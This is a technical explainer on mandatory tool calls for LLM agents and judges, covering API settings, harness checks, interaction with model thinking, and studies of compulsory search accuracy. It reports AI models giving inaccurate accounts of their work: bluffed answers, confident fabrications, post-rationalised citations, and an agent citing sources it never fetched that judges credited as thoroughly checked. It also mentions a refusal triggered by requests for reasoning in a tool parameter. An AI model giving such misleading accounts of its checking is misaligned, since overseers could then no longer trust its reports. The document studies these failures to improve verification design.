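# Mandatory tool calls for LLM agents, and what retrieved evidence guarantees

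## What it means to require a tool call before each judgement

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only write, so engineers build an agent around it to let it do more. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is software that holds the model's standing instructions and a set of tools (functions the model can request). The harness runs a loop in which it passes the conversation so far to the model, carries out whatever the model requests, and adds the result to the conversation. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer, and each step of it is called a turn.

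A tool call is a structured request that the model writes during a turn, such as a web search with the query filled in. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), the model only writes the call and its parameters, and the surrounding system, which holds the function code and credentials, executes it and can feed the result back to the model.

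Some builders add a rule to the agent's loop that requires at least one tool call, usually a search, before the agent gives its analysis or verdict. This rule, called mandatory calling, is meant to stop the model from relying only on parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge freezes when training ends, that it can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that the model cannot identify the passage behind an answer even when the answer is correct. The usual supplement is retrieval, which means fetching documents or passages from outside the model and placing them in its input.

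The rule matters most for judges, which are language models that score, compare or fact-check the output of other models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use judges to rank models, supply the reward signal in training and filter synthetic data. A judge's mistakes can therefore distort rankings, the training of other models and the datasets they learn from.

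### Fluency without knowledge

A model can write just as smoothly when it lacks a fact as when it has it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They attribute such errors partly to the kind of fact involved. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this initial training should invent at least a fifth of them. Later training does not remove these errors, because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always scores better than abstention (declining to give a definite answer).

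Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four open model families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) expressed moderate confidence in their correct answers and high confidence in their fabrications. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on the area under the ROC curve, which here amounts to the chance that a correct answer drew more confidence than a fabricated one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

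Those are not the strongest models of late 2026, and the strongest differ a good deal from one another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. On the previous version of the test, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The two versions use different questions, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but bluffing has clearly become less common in some models, though not all have stopped. Even the most accurate model on the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly.

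Outdated facts are harder to notice than invented ones because they were once correct. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a ten-week test of leading chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

Even when an agent uses tools, its report can mix what the tools returned with what the model added. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes agents that investigate computer outages. A statement that a machine's processor load passed 95% comes from a monitoring tool, but the next statement, that the load probably caused the slowdown, is the model's inference. An engineer reading the report cannot tell which is which unless a further layer separates them.

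### From fixed retrieval to free choice, and part of the way back

Researchers began supplying models with outside text before agents were common. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to a question and the model uses them to answer it. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system, let a model browse the web for evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) credits it as an early precedent for treating evidence collection as something the model itself does. In ReAct (2022), the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, a pattern that many agents still follow, including Kamelhar's outage investigators. The search always ran in the original RAG design, because the designer had fixed the sequence in advance. ReAct-style agents let the model choose whether and when to search, and mandatory calling removes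 part of that choice.

### Forms of the rule

In its strictest form, the rule requires a tool call in every turn that contains analysis. The analysis agent in the manufacturing system that *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026) describes comes close, because any non-trivial number in its output must come from a deterministic tool. Along with its result, the agent returns the calls it made, their outputs, and a map from each number to the output it came from. This record is called provenance, and another component checks that every number in the final recommendation traces back to the map. The requirement covers only numbers, so a turn without any needs no call, and the interpretation around the numbers can still come from the model's weights.

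A looser version requires a tool call only before the first turn, and the agent then reasons from whatever that search returned. This is close to the original RAG design and has the same weakness. Tang and colleagues attribute it to RAG's single retrieval pass, which cannot recover from a bad first query.

The obvious place to require a tool call from a judge is just before its verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that use tools, includes a prompt with this requirement. The judge must use a browser tool to open the pages cited in the answer under review, and check each relevant claim before it assigns a label. It may run its own searches only where the scoring guide asks for factual content, and a claim that still can't be verified gets a zero. A model can fail to follow this instruction, but a setting in the software interface can force the call.

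When tool calls are optional, the model decides whether to make one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) names this the "call-or-no-call" decision, and its experiments suggest that small changes in wording can alter it. The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts for each of seven models by substituting verbs. The models tended to call a tool when the verb asked for execution and to answer directly when it asked for analysis. Judging is a kind of analysis, so a judge that is free to choose may well skip the search.

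Selective calling uses a separate rule or predictor to decide whether to call a tool. Among the systems that Tang and colleagues review, FLARE searches when the model has low confidence in its next sentence, while Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether it can answer a question unaided. These methods save money when the signal they rely on is accurate, but a misleading signal could make them skip necessary searches. If a model states higher confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, as in the four open model families, a threshold on stated confidence would skip the search in just the cases that need one. Mandatory calling requires no such prediction, but it adds unnecessary searches,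 whose effect on accuracy varies by model and task.

### Six links between a call and a sound verdict

Suppose the rule works and the call takes place. A good deal must still go right before the verdict deserves the trust that a visible search invites. The whole chain runs as follows:

1. The agent made a call.
2. The call returned relevant evidence.
3. The agent read that evidence.
4. The verdict relies on it.
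5. The cited passage supports the claim.
6. The source is true.

Mandatory calling directly enforces only the first link, as the notation of You and colleagues shows. They write a judge without tools as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer under review, C is the supplied context, and ŷ is the verdict. A judge that seeks evidence works in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ, such as a search, receives an observation oₜ, and updates its state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). When the process ends at step T, it delivers ŷ = g(s_T). A forced call guarantees that some action comes before the verdict, but it doesn't constrain u or g, so the verdict could be the same whatever the observation contained. You and colleagues therefore require more than additional calls before they count a system as an evidence-seeking judge. Its findings must inform a later assessment or the verdict itself.

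How much can go wrong depends on the tool. Wu and colleagues observe that a calculator's output is unambiguous. Most of the risk in using one is that the model enters the wrong expression. With a web search, every step can go wrong.

Reliance, support and truth are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others. A verdict relies on a passage if different content in the passage would have changed the verdict. A passage supports a claim if a reader could conclude that, according to the passage, the claim is true. The passage itself may still be wrong about the world. A model may also settle on an answer first and attach a source afterwards, which is called post-rationalisation, and that source can support the claim without having influenced the answer. Tang and colleagues point out that an accurate citation cannot establish that the passage caused the answer. To find that out, an experimenter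 has to remove the passage, or replace it with a contradictory one, and see whether the answer changes.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that issue refunds, update records and take other consequential steps. They note that a log shows what information was available and what the agent did, but that neither establishes what the model internally relied on.

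### One verdict, six ways to break it

In this invented example, an agent grades another model's answers to factual questions. One question is when the lighthouse at Kestrel Point was first lit, and the model answered 1887. The agent marks the answer correct. In its explanation, it writes that it searched for the lighthouse's history and found 1887 confirmed on the harbour trust's page, which it cites. The agent could have produced this explanation, word for word, after doing different things.

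The agent may not have searched before writing the sentence about the harbour trust. If the builder required a call only on the first turn, the agent could have used it for an earlier question in the batch, then generated this sentence from the model's weights.

The search may also have run and returned a harbour trust's page about a different Kestrel Point, on another coast, where the light does date from 1887.

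In another version, the right page was the top search result, but the agent never opened it. It saw only the title and a two-line extract with no date. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes real search agents that finalise an answer without reading anything, and tests a gate to prevent this.

In another possible case, the agent opens the page and finds 1887 there, but the model already learned that date in training and would have written "correct" even if the page had given 1889. The verdict is right and the citation is sound, so the fault will appear only on a later question where the model's memory and the source disagree.

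The verdict may instead have depended on the page, but the page gives 1887 as the year masons laid the foundation stone, two years before the keepers lit the lamp.

Finally, the page may state plainly that the lamp was first lit in 1887 and be wrong, because someone at the trust copied a misprint from an old guidebook. Agents can trust what a tool returns too readily, and Lin and colleagues mention EnvTrustBench, a benchmark for this overtrust in stale or manipulated observations.

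A supervisor who sees only the written explanation cannot tell any of these cases from one in which everything went well. The raw tool log would show the missing search and the unopened page. To catch the wrong Kestrel Point or the foundation stone, somebody has to check the claim against the page. The verdict already settled from memory can't be detected from the log, only by rerunning the case with an altered page. Detecting the misprint requires a second source.

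Flynt documents a real case similar to the invented one. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had access to the files of a simulated company and was asked whether a certain page involving an employee named Jamie had appeared on the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The page had appeared, but the agent replied that Jamie had created no such page. It cited a plausible meeting and a different wiki page, but had never fetched the page that would have refuted its answer. Flynt then gave the question and the agent's written answer, without the log, to two judge models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity for that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Flynt's own scorer, which compares the answer with the known state of the files and the log with the documents the agent should have checked, gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. This is only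 one case, and the judges might have done better with the log. Still, the agent had used its tools, so a rule requiring at least one call would have accepted its answer.

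## How a call is forced, and what forcing does to the model's reasoning

A builder can require a tool call with an instruction in the prompt, a setting in the provider's API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), or a check in the harness. Only the API setting prevents the model from answering before it calls a tool. On many models, the setting also prevents the model from reasoning before the call, so Anthropic has withdrawn it from its strongest models.

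### Telling the model to search

The simplest method is to instruct the model to call a tool, as in AJ-Bench's judge prompt or the "Force" prompt in When2Tool, a test of when models call tools, but nothing enforces the instruction. The Chinese company Moonshot warns in the documentation for its Kimi models that a model may answer from memory without calling a tool.

Newer models seem to follow instructions to call a tool more often. Anthropic writes in *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* that the model follows explicit tool instructions reliably. Narrative, a data platform that lets customers run reasoning models with tools, tells them that such a model "generally calls" the tool it has been told to call. Neither company gives a failure rate. If a judge grades tens of thousands of answers, one omission in a thousand would leave dozens of verdicts made without a search.

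Builders can at least put the instruction where it applies. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* includes an example in which an electronics shop's customer asks whether opened headphones can be returned. Straight after the question, the shop's software adds a system message, which is an instruction from the builder rather than the user. The message names the help-centre search tool, states that the application requires a call on this turn, and tells Claude to open its response with that call. A builder can also set such a message to expire when the next user message arrives, which suits an agent that must search before only some turns.

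### Settings that leave no alternative

Each pass through the agent's loop is a separate request to the model. In most providers' APIs, the `tool_choice` parameter controls what the model may do in response to each request. The default, `auto`, makes tool calls optional. The compulsory settings in the table come from OpenAI's *Function calling*, Anthropic's *Define tools*, Moonshot's pages on Kimi, and Mintlify's *Function Calling*, a copy of Google Cloud's Gemini documentation.

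| Provider | At least one call to any tool | A call to a particular tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `any` | `tool`, with the tool's name |
| OpenAI | `required` | a function object with the tool's name |
| Kimi | `required` | a function object with the tool's name |
| Google Gemini | `ANY` | `ANY`, with a list of allowed functions |

When a builder chooses `any` or `tool`, Anthropic's API forces a tool call through prefill, which means it supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Create a Message Batch* explains that the model continues immediately from prefilled text. In this case, that text commits the model to a tool call. The model still fills in the arguments, such as the search query, but it cannot write an explanation first, even if the user asks for one.

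Software that runs open models can also force a call with a grammar, a set of rules that limits which symbols the model can produce next. The open-source program vLLM does this for Kimi K2. Its grammar can allow reasoning before the call, so whether a forced call suppresses reasoning depends on how the provider implements the setting.

The setting guarantees that the model calls a tool and, if the builder names one, that it calls that tool. Strict mode, a further option, guarantees that the arguments have the right form. Neither guarantees that the query is sensible.

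The guarantee also covers only one request. If the harness leaves `required` on, the model must call a tool again after every result and can never write a plain answer. Kimi's documentation recommends `required` for mandatory retrieval, and advises builders to set it on the first turn and return to `auto` once retrieval is done. Its example forces a function called `search_tools`, which finds suitable tools rather than evidence, but the same approach works for a document search.

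Some failures come from the code around the model. LiteLLM, a gateway that lets one program use several providers, translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`. Requests that worked on Claude Fable 5 therefore fail on Fable 5.1, which rejects `any`. *New API feature*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an older problem. When a developer forced a call, the API gave "stop" as the reason the response had ended, instead of the "tool_calls" it gave for a voluntary call. A harness that checked only this field could miss the forced call.

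### The conflict with thinking

Many current models reason at length in a separate "thinking" stage before they reply. In 2025, Anthropic warned that forcing a tool call prevented the model from writing any visible reasoning before the call. Its API also returned an error when a request combined forcing with extended thinking, which was then optional. Based on its tests, Anthropic said the missing reasoning should not reduce performance.

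That reassurance is still on the current page, a few lines above a warning that forced calls skip thinking on every model that accepts them. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls, and their responses then begin with the call. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a call is forced. Anthropic's reason for the change, given in its notes on Fable 5.1, is that thinking is always on in that model and a forced call would skip it, so the model would reason inside the tool's arguments and make them worse. Anthropic publishes no figures for this explanation or for the earlier reassurance. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the reassurance describes older models, which did less of their reasoning before a call.

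According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, those models also reject prefill, so builders cannot get around the restriction by writing the start of the reply themselves. Anthropic recommends `auto`, with the tool named in the instruction and strict mode on, but strict mode applies only once the model has decided to make a call. The API therefore no longer offers mandatory calling for Anthropic's strongest models, and a builder who wants more than an instruction has to enforce the rule in the harness.

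The other providers' restrictions are narrower. Kimi's API rejects a request that forces a particular tool while thinking is on, and thinking is always on for Kimi K3. The API still accepts `required`, which forces a search if the request declares only a search tool. OpenAI lists no conflict between `required` and reasoning in its guide, but it also doesn't promise that the model will reason before a forced call.

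OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, does not support function tools together with reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to an error message posted by a user of the web publishing system Drupal. The remedies listed in the message are to move to the newer Responses interface or to turn reasoning off. Turning reasoning off makes the agent work, but it then does not reason on any turn where tools are available, even if calling one is optional.

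Narrative rejects any request that asks for both thinking and a forced call, because some models would otherwise accept it, stop reasoning and give an answer a fraction of the usual length. The company says these answers are measurably worse, though it has not published the measurements, and that nothing in the response would show that the model had stopped reasoning.

### Rejecting an answer that no call preceded

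The harness can let the model reply freely and then inspect the reply for a tool call. One sample program in OpenAI's guide does this in a few lines, asking for a horoscope, looking for a call to the horoscope function, and stopping with an error if it finds none. This check works with any model and doesn't interfere with thinking. It can't make the model search, but it can stop the system from returning a verdict when the model hasn't searched.

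If the check scans the whole conversation, a search made for the previous question in a batch will satisfy it, as in the first version of the lighthouse example. The check should count only calls that returned something, because a search can fail. Even then, a pointless query will pass. READ-GATE, the gate tested in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, is stricter because it checks for reading as well as searching.

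If the harness leaves a rejected answer in the conversation and asks for a search, the model can see that answer when it writes the query, which seems likely to encourage post-rationalisation. Deleting the draft and asking again is safer. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's API returns an error if a program changes earlier messages and then sends back the thinking that followed them, but deleting the latest reply is safe because no thinking follows it.

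### What happens when a model must answer in a fixed form

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to reason and fill in a form at the same time. The main test used 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard mathematics dataset. In one condition, the prompt told the model to think step by step. In another, the model had to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, using a long template for restating the problem, listing the known values, working through each step and checking the result. Longer instructions might lower accuracy on their own, so Fan added a third condition that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

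| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Most of Haiku's 36-point loss came from a limit on response length. Fan capped responses at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and 49% of Haiku's responses under the JSON template hit the cap. With a cap four times as high, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than five points below its free-form result. GPT-4o-mini never hit the original cap, and raising it barely helped, so its 28-point loss does seem to come from having to reason and format at once.

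Sonnet may not be as immune as the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the JSON condition for a related experiment, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% the first time. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider was serving the model, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, but has no direct evidence of this.

The models did much better when Fan told them to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then convert the solution to JSON. In that batch, Haiku rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% without JSON, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% without JSON. The new prompt also divided the task into phases, which may itself have helped, since GPT-4o did better with the new prompt than with plain step-by-step reasoning.

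Fan tested forced function calling on GPT-4o-mini. The model solved 60% of the problems with free reasoning, 51% when the API required only valid JSON, 34% with the long template, and 10% when `tool_choice` forced a function call. With the forced call, its median response fell from 752 tokens to 328. The model wrote only the function's arguments, so it had to give its answer with no working beforehand.

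The model used this function to submit its answer. Fan calls the condition "forced submission" and describes the model as compressing its reasoning into the function's parameters. The paper does not include the function's definition, but the problems needed no outside information and the design involved no search. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when Fan gave it a round of free reasoning before the structured submission, almost the same as with no function.

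The drop from 60% to 10% therefore doesn't measure the effect of forcing a search. A model forced to search has to produce only a query at that moment. It gives its verdict in a later request, after the results have arrived, and by then the harness can have returned the setting to `auto`. The model does lose the chance to think about the query. In the lighthouse example, the judge might have realized with a moment's thought that there could be two places called Kestrel Point and that the query should name the coast. Fan's experiment doesn't address how much such thinking improves queries.

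The result does apply to a common way of building judges. Many builders want a score that a program can read, so they give the judge a second tool, such as `submit_verdict`, and leave `required` on throughout. This forces both the search and the format of the verdict. If the model skips thinking when forced, the judge must score the answer without first reasoning about what it found, which is much closer to Fan's experiment.

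The size of the loss is uncertain even there. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7's score on a set of very hard competition problems fell only from 96.2% to 91.0% under the JSON template, and reached 94.7% with the same template when extended thinking was on. Neither difference from free-form reasoning was statistically significant. Judging is also a different task from mathematics. In a single run, the template raised Haiku's score on multiple-choice law questions by 15 points, perhaps because it made the model consider every option, but lowered its score on physics questions by 13. A scoring guide that makes a judge examine each claim in turn might help similarly.

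One possible fix is to add a reasoning field to the required output format. GPT-4o scored 17% when Fan's JSON had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. However, Anthropic warns that requesting Claude's step-by-step reasoning in a tool parameter can trigger a refusal, and suggests requesting a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

### A turn that leaves room to reason

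A fairly simple solution to these problems is to separate the reasoning, the call and the formatted verdict. The model reasons about what it needs to find out, makes the call, reads the result, reasons again, and only then writes the formatted verdict. The harness enforces the call, and `tool_choice` stays at `auto` until the final request.

```
messages = [instructions, question, answer_to_judge]
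messages += "Work out what needs checking, then call search."

repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = model(messages, tools, tool_choice="auto")
    if reply contains a search call: stop repeating
    discard reply
    messages += "A search is required before any verdict."

if no search call was made: return "no verdict"

while reply contains tool calls:
    messages += reply                    # complete, with its reasoning
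    messages += run(reply.tool_calls)    # search results or page text
    reply = model(messages, tools, tool_choice="auto")

messages += reply                        # free reasoning on the evidence
messages += "Now give the verdict in the required format."
return model(messages, tools, tool_choice="none")
```

The `tools` list would hold a search function and one that opens a page. The list stays the same throughout because, on Claude Fable 5.2, changing the tools mid-conversation counts as an edit to the earlier conversation. The last request must not call any tools, so it sets `tool_choice` to `none`, which blocks calls without changing the list. A working version would also limit the number of searches and handle any that fail.

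The harness sends each of the model's replies back to it in full, as most providers require. OpenAI requires developers to return a model's reasoning items along with the tool results, and Kimi's *Reasoning Effort* gives the same rule for K3. Gemini 3 attaches an encrypted record of its reasoning to a function call, and according to Google's *Thought signatures*, the API returns an error if the application omits that record. If a harness kept only the visible text, the model would at best process the search results without its earlier reasoning about why it had searched.

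Some models, such as Claude Opus 5, accept forced calls but skip thinking when they make them. On these models, the builder can split the first step into two requests. In the first, the builder sets `tool_choice` to `none` and asks for a short plan of what to check. In the second, the builder forces the search, with the plan already in the conversation. This takes an extra request but restores the API's guarantee, and it has the same structure as the two-round arrangement in which GPT-4o-mini scored 59%.

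The final request should ask for a short form. In another of Fan's experiments, Haiku scored 90.3% with a JSON format that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and 55.3% with the long template. The response cap probably explains much of that gap too. The judge has already written out its reasoning by then, so the form needs little more than the verdict and the passages that support it.

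Free reasoning before the search can also bias the search. A judge that reasons at length about whether the lamp was first lit in 1887 may reach a verdict before it writes a query, and may then search only for confirmation. The prompt in the pseudocode therefore has the judge identify what needs checking and leave the verdict for later, but the judge can still reach one while reasoning.

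## Accuracy when agents always, never or optionally call a tool

Compulsory web searches usually make a model's answers more accurate, but a search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Models that already know more have more right answers that a search could change. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models on the same tasks with no tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice of whether to call the tool.

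### Need, utility and a limited budget

For each question x, the experiment produces two scores between 0 and 1 that matter here. The score without a tool is s_NT(x), and the score with a compulsory call is s_AT(x). The model needs help with x if s_NT(x) falls below a threshold for an acceptable answer. The utility of the call is the difference between the scores:

Δ(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x)

No score can exceed 1, so Δ(x) is at most 1 − s_NT(x). A model that would answer perfectly without searching can't improve its score by searching, and may lower it. Needing a search doesn't guarantee that it will help, because the search may return nothing useful or the model may misread the results.

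Suppose the builder can afford only K calls. The best plan spends them on the K questions with the largest positive utility. If S_K is that set of questions, the total gain is:

Gain_K = Σ Δ(x), summed over every x in S_K

If each call has a price, the plan also skips any question where the expected gain from a call is worth less than that price. If calls are free and unlimited, the plan makes every call with positive utility and no others.

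Most of the models overspent when they had to keep to a budget themselves, even when the prompt stated the price of a call and the number of calls left. When they also had to work out how many calls were left, none of them controlled its spending.

### Five hundred names

The main test used 500 names of people, places, products and other things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half had no Wikipedia page. The model wrote a paragraph about each of the 500. GPT-4o then split the paragraph into separate claims and checked them with its own web search. The score was the share of claims GPT-4o judged correct.

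The search tool returned up to five Google results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The models could not open the pages. In the compulsory condition, the harness prompted the model to search. If the model did not search, the harness ran a search with the original question as the query.

In the table below, the figures in brackets give the percentage of names for which the model searched. The last column shows the result of picking the better of the two answers for each name after seeing both scores.

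| Model | No tool | Always | Free choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30) | 0.81 (61) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56) | 0.88 (51) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95) | 0.87 (60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100) | 0.83 (57) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0) | 0.88 (51) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92) | 0.85 (59) |
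| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32) | 0.94 (39) |

All seven models were at least as accurate when they had to search for every name as when they could choose whether to search. The two conditions differed little for Llama, Gemma and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which searched for almost every name even when they had the choice. Mistral never searched by choice, and requiring it to search produced the largest improvement, from 0.70 to 0.83. GPT-OSS-120B chose to search for only 30% of the names, but this raised its accuracy by 0.11, compared with 0.15 for searching for all of them. The results barely changed when Wu and colleagues repeated GPT-OSS-120B's runs with three other search services.

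The hindsight optimum can't be deployed, because an agent must decide whether to search before it knows what the search will return, and it would also need a grader to score both finished answers. The optimum probably also overstates the benefit of choosing when to search. Even if the tool had no effect and the two answers differed only by chance, picking the higher score each time would raise the average. GPT-5.5 ran with its randomness setting at 1, so its two paragraphs would have differed even if neither had involved a search. Some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is therefore likely to be chance, which no rule for deciding when to search could exploit.

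### What the searches did to GPT-OSS-120B's answers

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average. To separate them, Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or more) bands. They counted the model as needing help wherever its answer without a tool scored in the low or middle band.

| | Moved up a band | Stayed | Moved down a band |
|---|---|---|---|
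| Needed help (350 names) | 154 | 188 | 8 |
| Did not need help (150 names) | – | 102 | 48 |

Search improved 44% of the answers that needed help and worsened 32% of those that didn't. The bands are wide, so these percentages leave out many smaller changes. Choosing the better option for each name in hindsight would mean searching for 61% of the names, so about 300 answers scored at least slightly higher with search, roughly twice the number that moved up a band.

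One of the damaged answers was about the name "Sky Blue". Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the two clubs, and its score fell to 0.58. It had relied on the retrieved pages, but they were about a different subject and included details that it could get wrong.

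The 32% probably overstates the harm. The 150 answers were chosen for their high scores, so some will have scored well by luck and would tend to do worse on a second run even without a search. The same effect exaggerates the gains among the other 350, but it doesn't bias the average over all 500. The share of answers that got worse also depends on how quality is measured. When an LLM judge rated completeness instead, only 11% of the answers with top marks got worse after a search, and for relevance the figure was 8.5%.

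### When a compulsory call pays

These counts lead to a simple test for the rule. Let n be the share of questions with which the model needs help. Let r be the share of those that a call improves, minus the few that it makes worse, and let d be the share of the remaining questions that a call damages. If every improvement and every loss counts equally, the average change from compulsory calling is:

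change = n·r − (1 − n)·d

The rule raises average accuracy when this is positive, which happens when:

n > d / (r + d)

For GPT-OSS-120B, r is (154 − 8)/350, or 0.42, and d is 48/150, or 0.32, so the break-even point is 43%. The model needed help with 70% of the names, well above break-even, and the rule improved a net 98 of the 500 answers.

Suppose the model knew more but r and d stayed the same. If it needed help with half the names, a compulsory search would improve about 104 answers on balance and damage 80, for a net gain of 24. If it needed help with 30%, the search would improve 63 and damage 112, for a net loss of 49. As the model learns to answer more questions alone, there are fewer that a call can help with and more where it can only hurt.

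In practice, r and d do not stay the same. A stronger model may be better at ignoring bad results, which lowers d, but the questions it still can't answer may be obscure ones on which search also fails, which lowers r. A second test by Wu and colleagues allows an exact comparison. Its 314 short factual questions have fixed answers, so each reply is either right or wrong, and the optimum is right whenever the reply with search or the reply without it is right. Subtracting the no-tool score from the optimum therefore gives the share of questions on which search turned a wrong answer into a right one, and subtracting the always-call score gives the share on which it did the reverse.

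| Percentage of all questions | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 38 | 65 |
| Fixed by search | 41 | 11 |
| Broken by search | 3 | 19 |
| Right with compulsory search | 76 | 57 |

GPT-OSS-120B would benefit from compulsory search if it needed help with more than 11% of the questions, and it needed help with 62%. GPT-5.5 needed help with only 35%, below its break-even point of 48%, so compulsory search lowered its accuracy by eight points.

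Search turned a surprising number of correct answers from GPT-5.5, the stronger model, into wrong ones, and the test's design may be part of the reason. One question asks for the richest billionaire in China. If the reference answer is out of date, a model that searches and reports the current one gets no credit. Replies were also limited to 512 tokens, which Wu and colleagues say may understate the value of tools for models that can reason at greater length. Compulsory search also hurt a different model on another test, lowering GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45 on 500 questions based on real user requests.

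The trend still matters for anyone building an agent now, because OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and a compulsory search can improve accuracy less when the model answers more questions correctly without it. Some tasks will still require a search. For example, a judge that checks claims about last week's news has to search no matter how much it already knows.

### Prompts that encourage or discourage calls

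Wu and colleagues used their harness to enforce compulsory searches, whereas *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what prompts alone can do. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments that test calculation, factual knowledge and the tracing of step-by-step procedures such as short programs. Tasks in 15 of the environments take one step. Tasks in the other three take three steps, with each result used in the next step.

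Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy knowledge task is to say when humans first landed on the Moon. A hard one is to say when the Accord of Velmorath was signed, which the model has to look up because the researchers invented the accord. Without tools, the six models tested (four Qwen3 and two Llama) averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

The researchers gave each model five versions of the prompt:

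- Force: tool use is mandatory.
- Default: no instruction about when to call.
- Necessary: call a tool only if necessary.
- Sparse: tools are expensive, so use them sparingly.
- No Tool: do not use any tools.

In the Default setting, the models made many tool calls even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy one-step tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls, but it solves only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so many of its calls were probably justified.

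Prompts that discourage tool calls reduce them, but they also remove useful calls. Averaged over the six models, the Sparse prompt removed 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks it removed only 0.35 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, so the accuracy loss per call removed was almost three times as large as on easy tasks. The milder Necessary prompt changed very little.

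Force was more accurate than Default on the three-step tasks for five of the six models. Llama-3.3-70B gained the most, rising from 62.4% to 77.8%, and the other four gained between 0.5 and 7.6 points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 76.1%.

Sun and colleagues also tried the prompts with Qwen3-4B on 1,313 questions from six public question-answering sets, using real search. The model searched less with Force than with Default, 1,660 times against 3,096. It seems to have treated one search as enough to satisfy the instruction, and made fewer follow-up searches on questions that take several steps. Accuracy stayed within a point of Default on five of the sets and rose on the sixth, which had only 63 questions. With No Tool, the model still searched 847 times, which shows that a prompt doesn't reliably control tool use.

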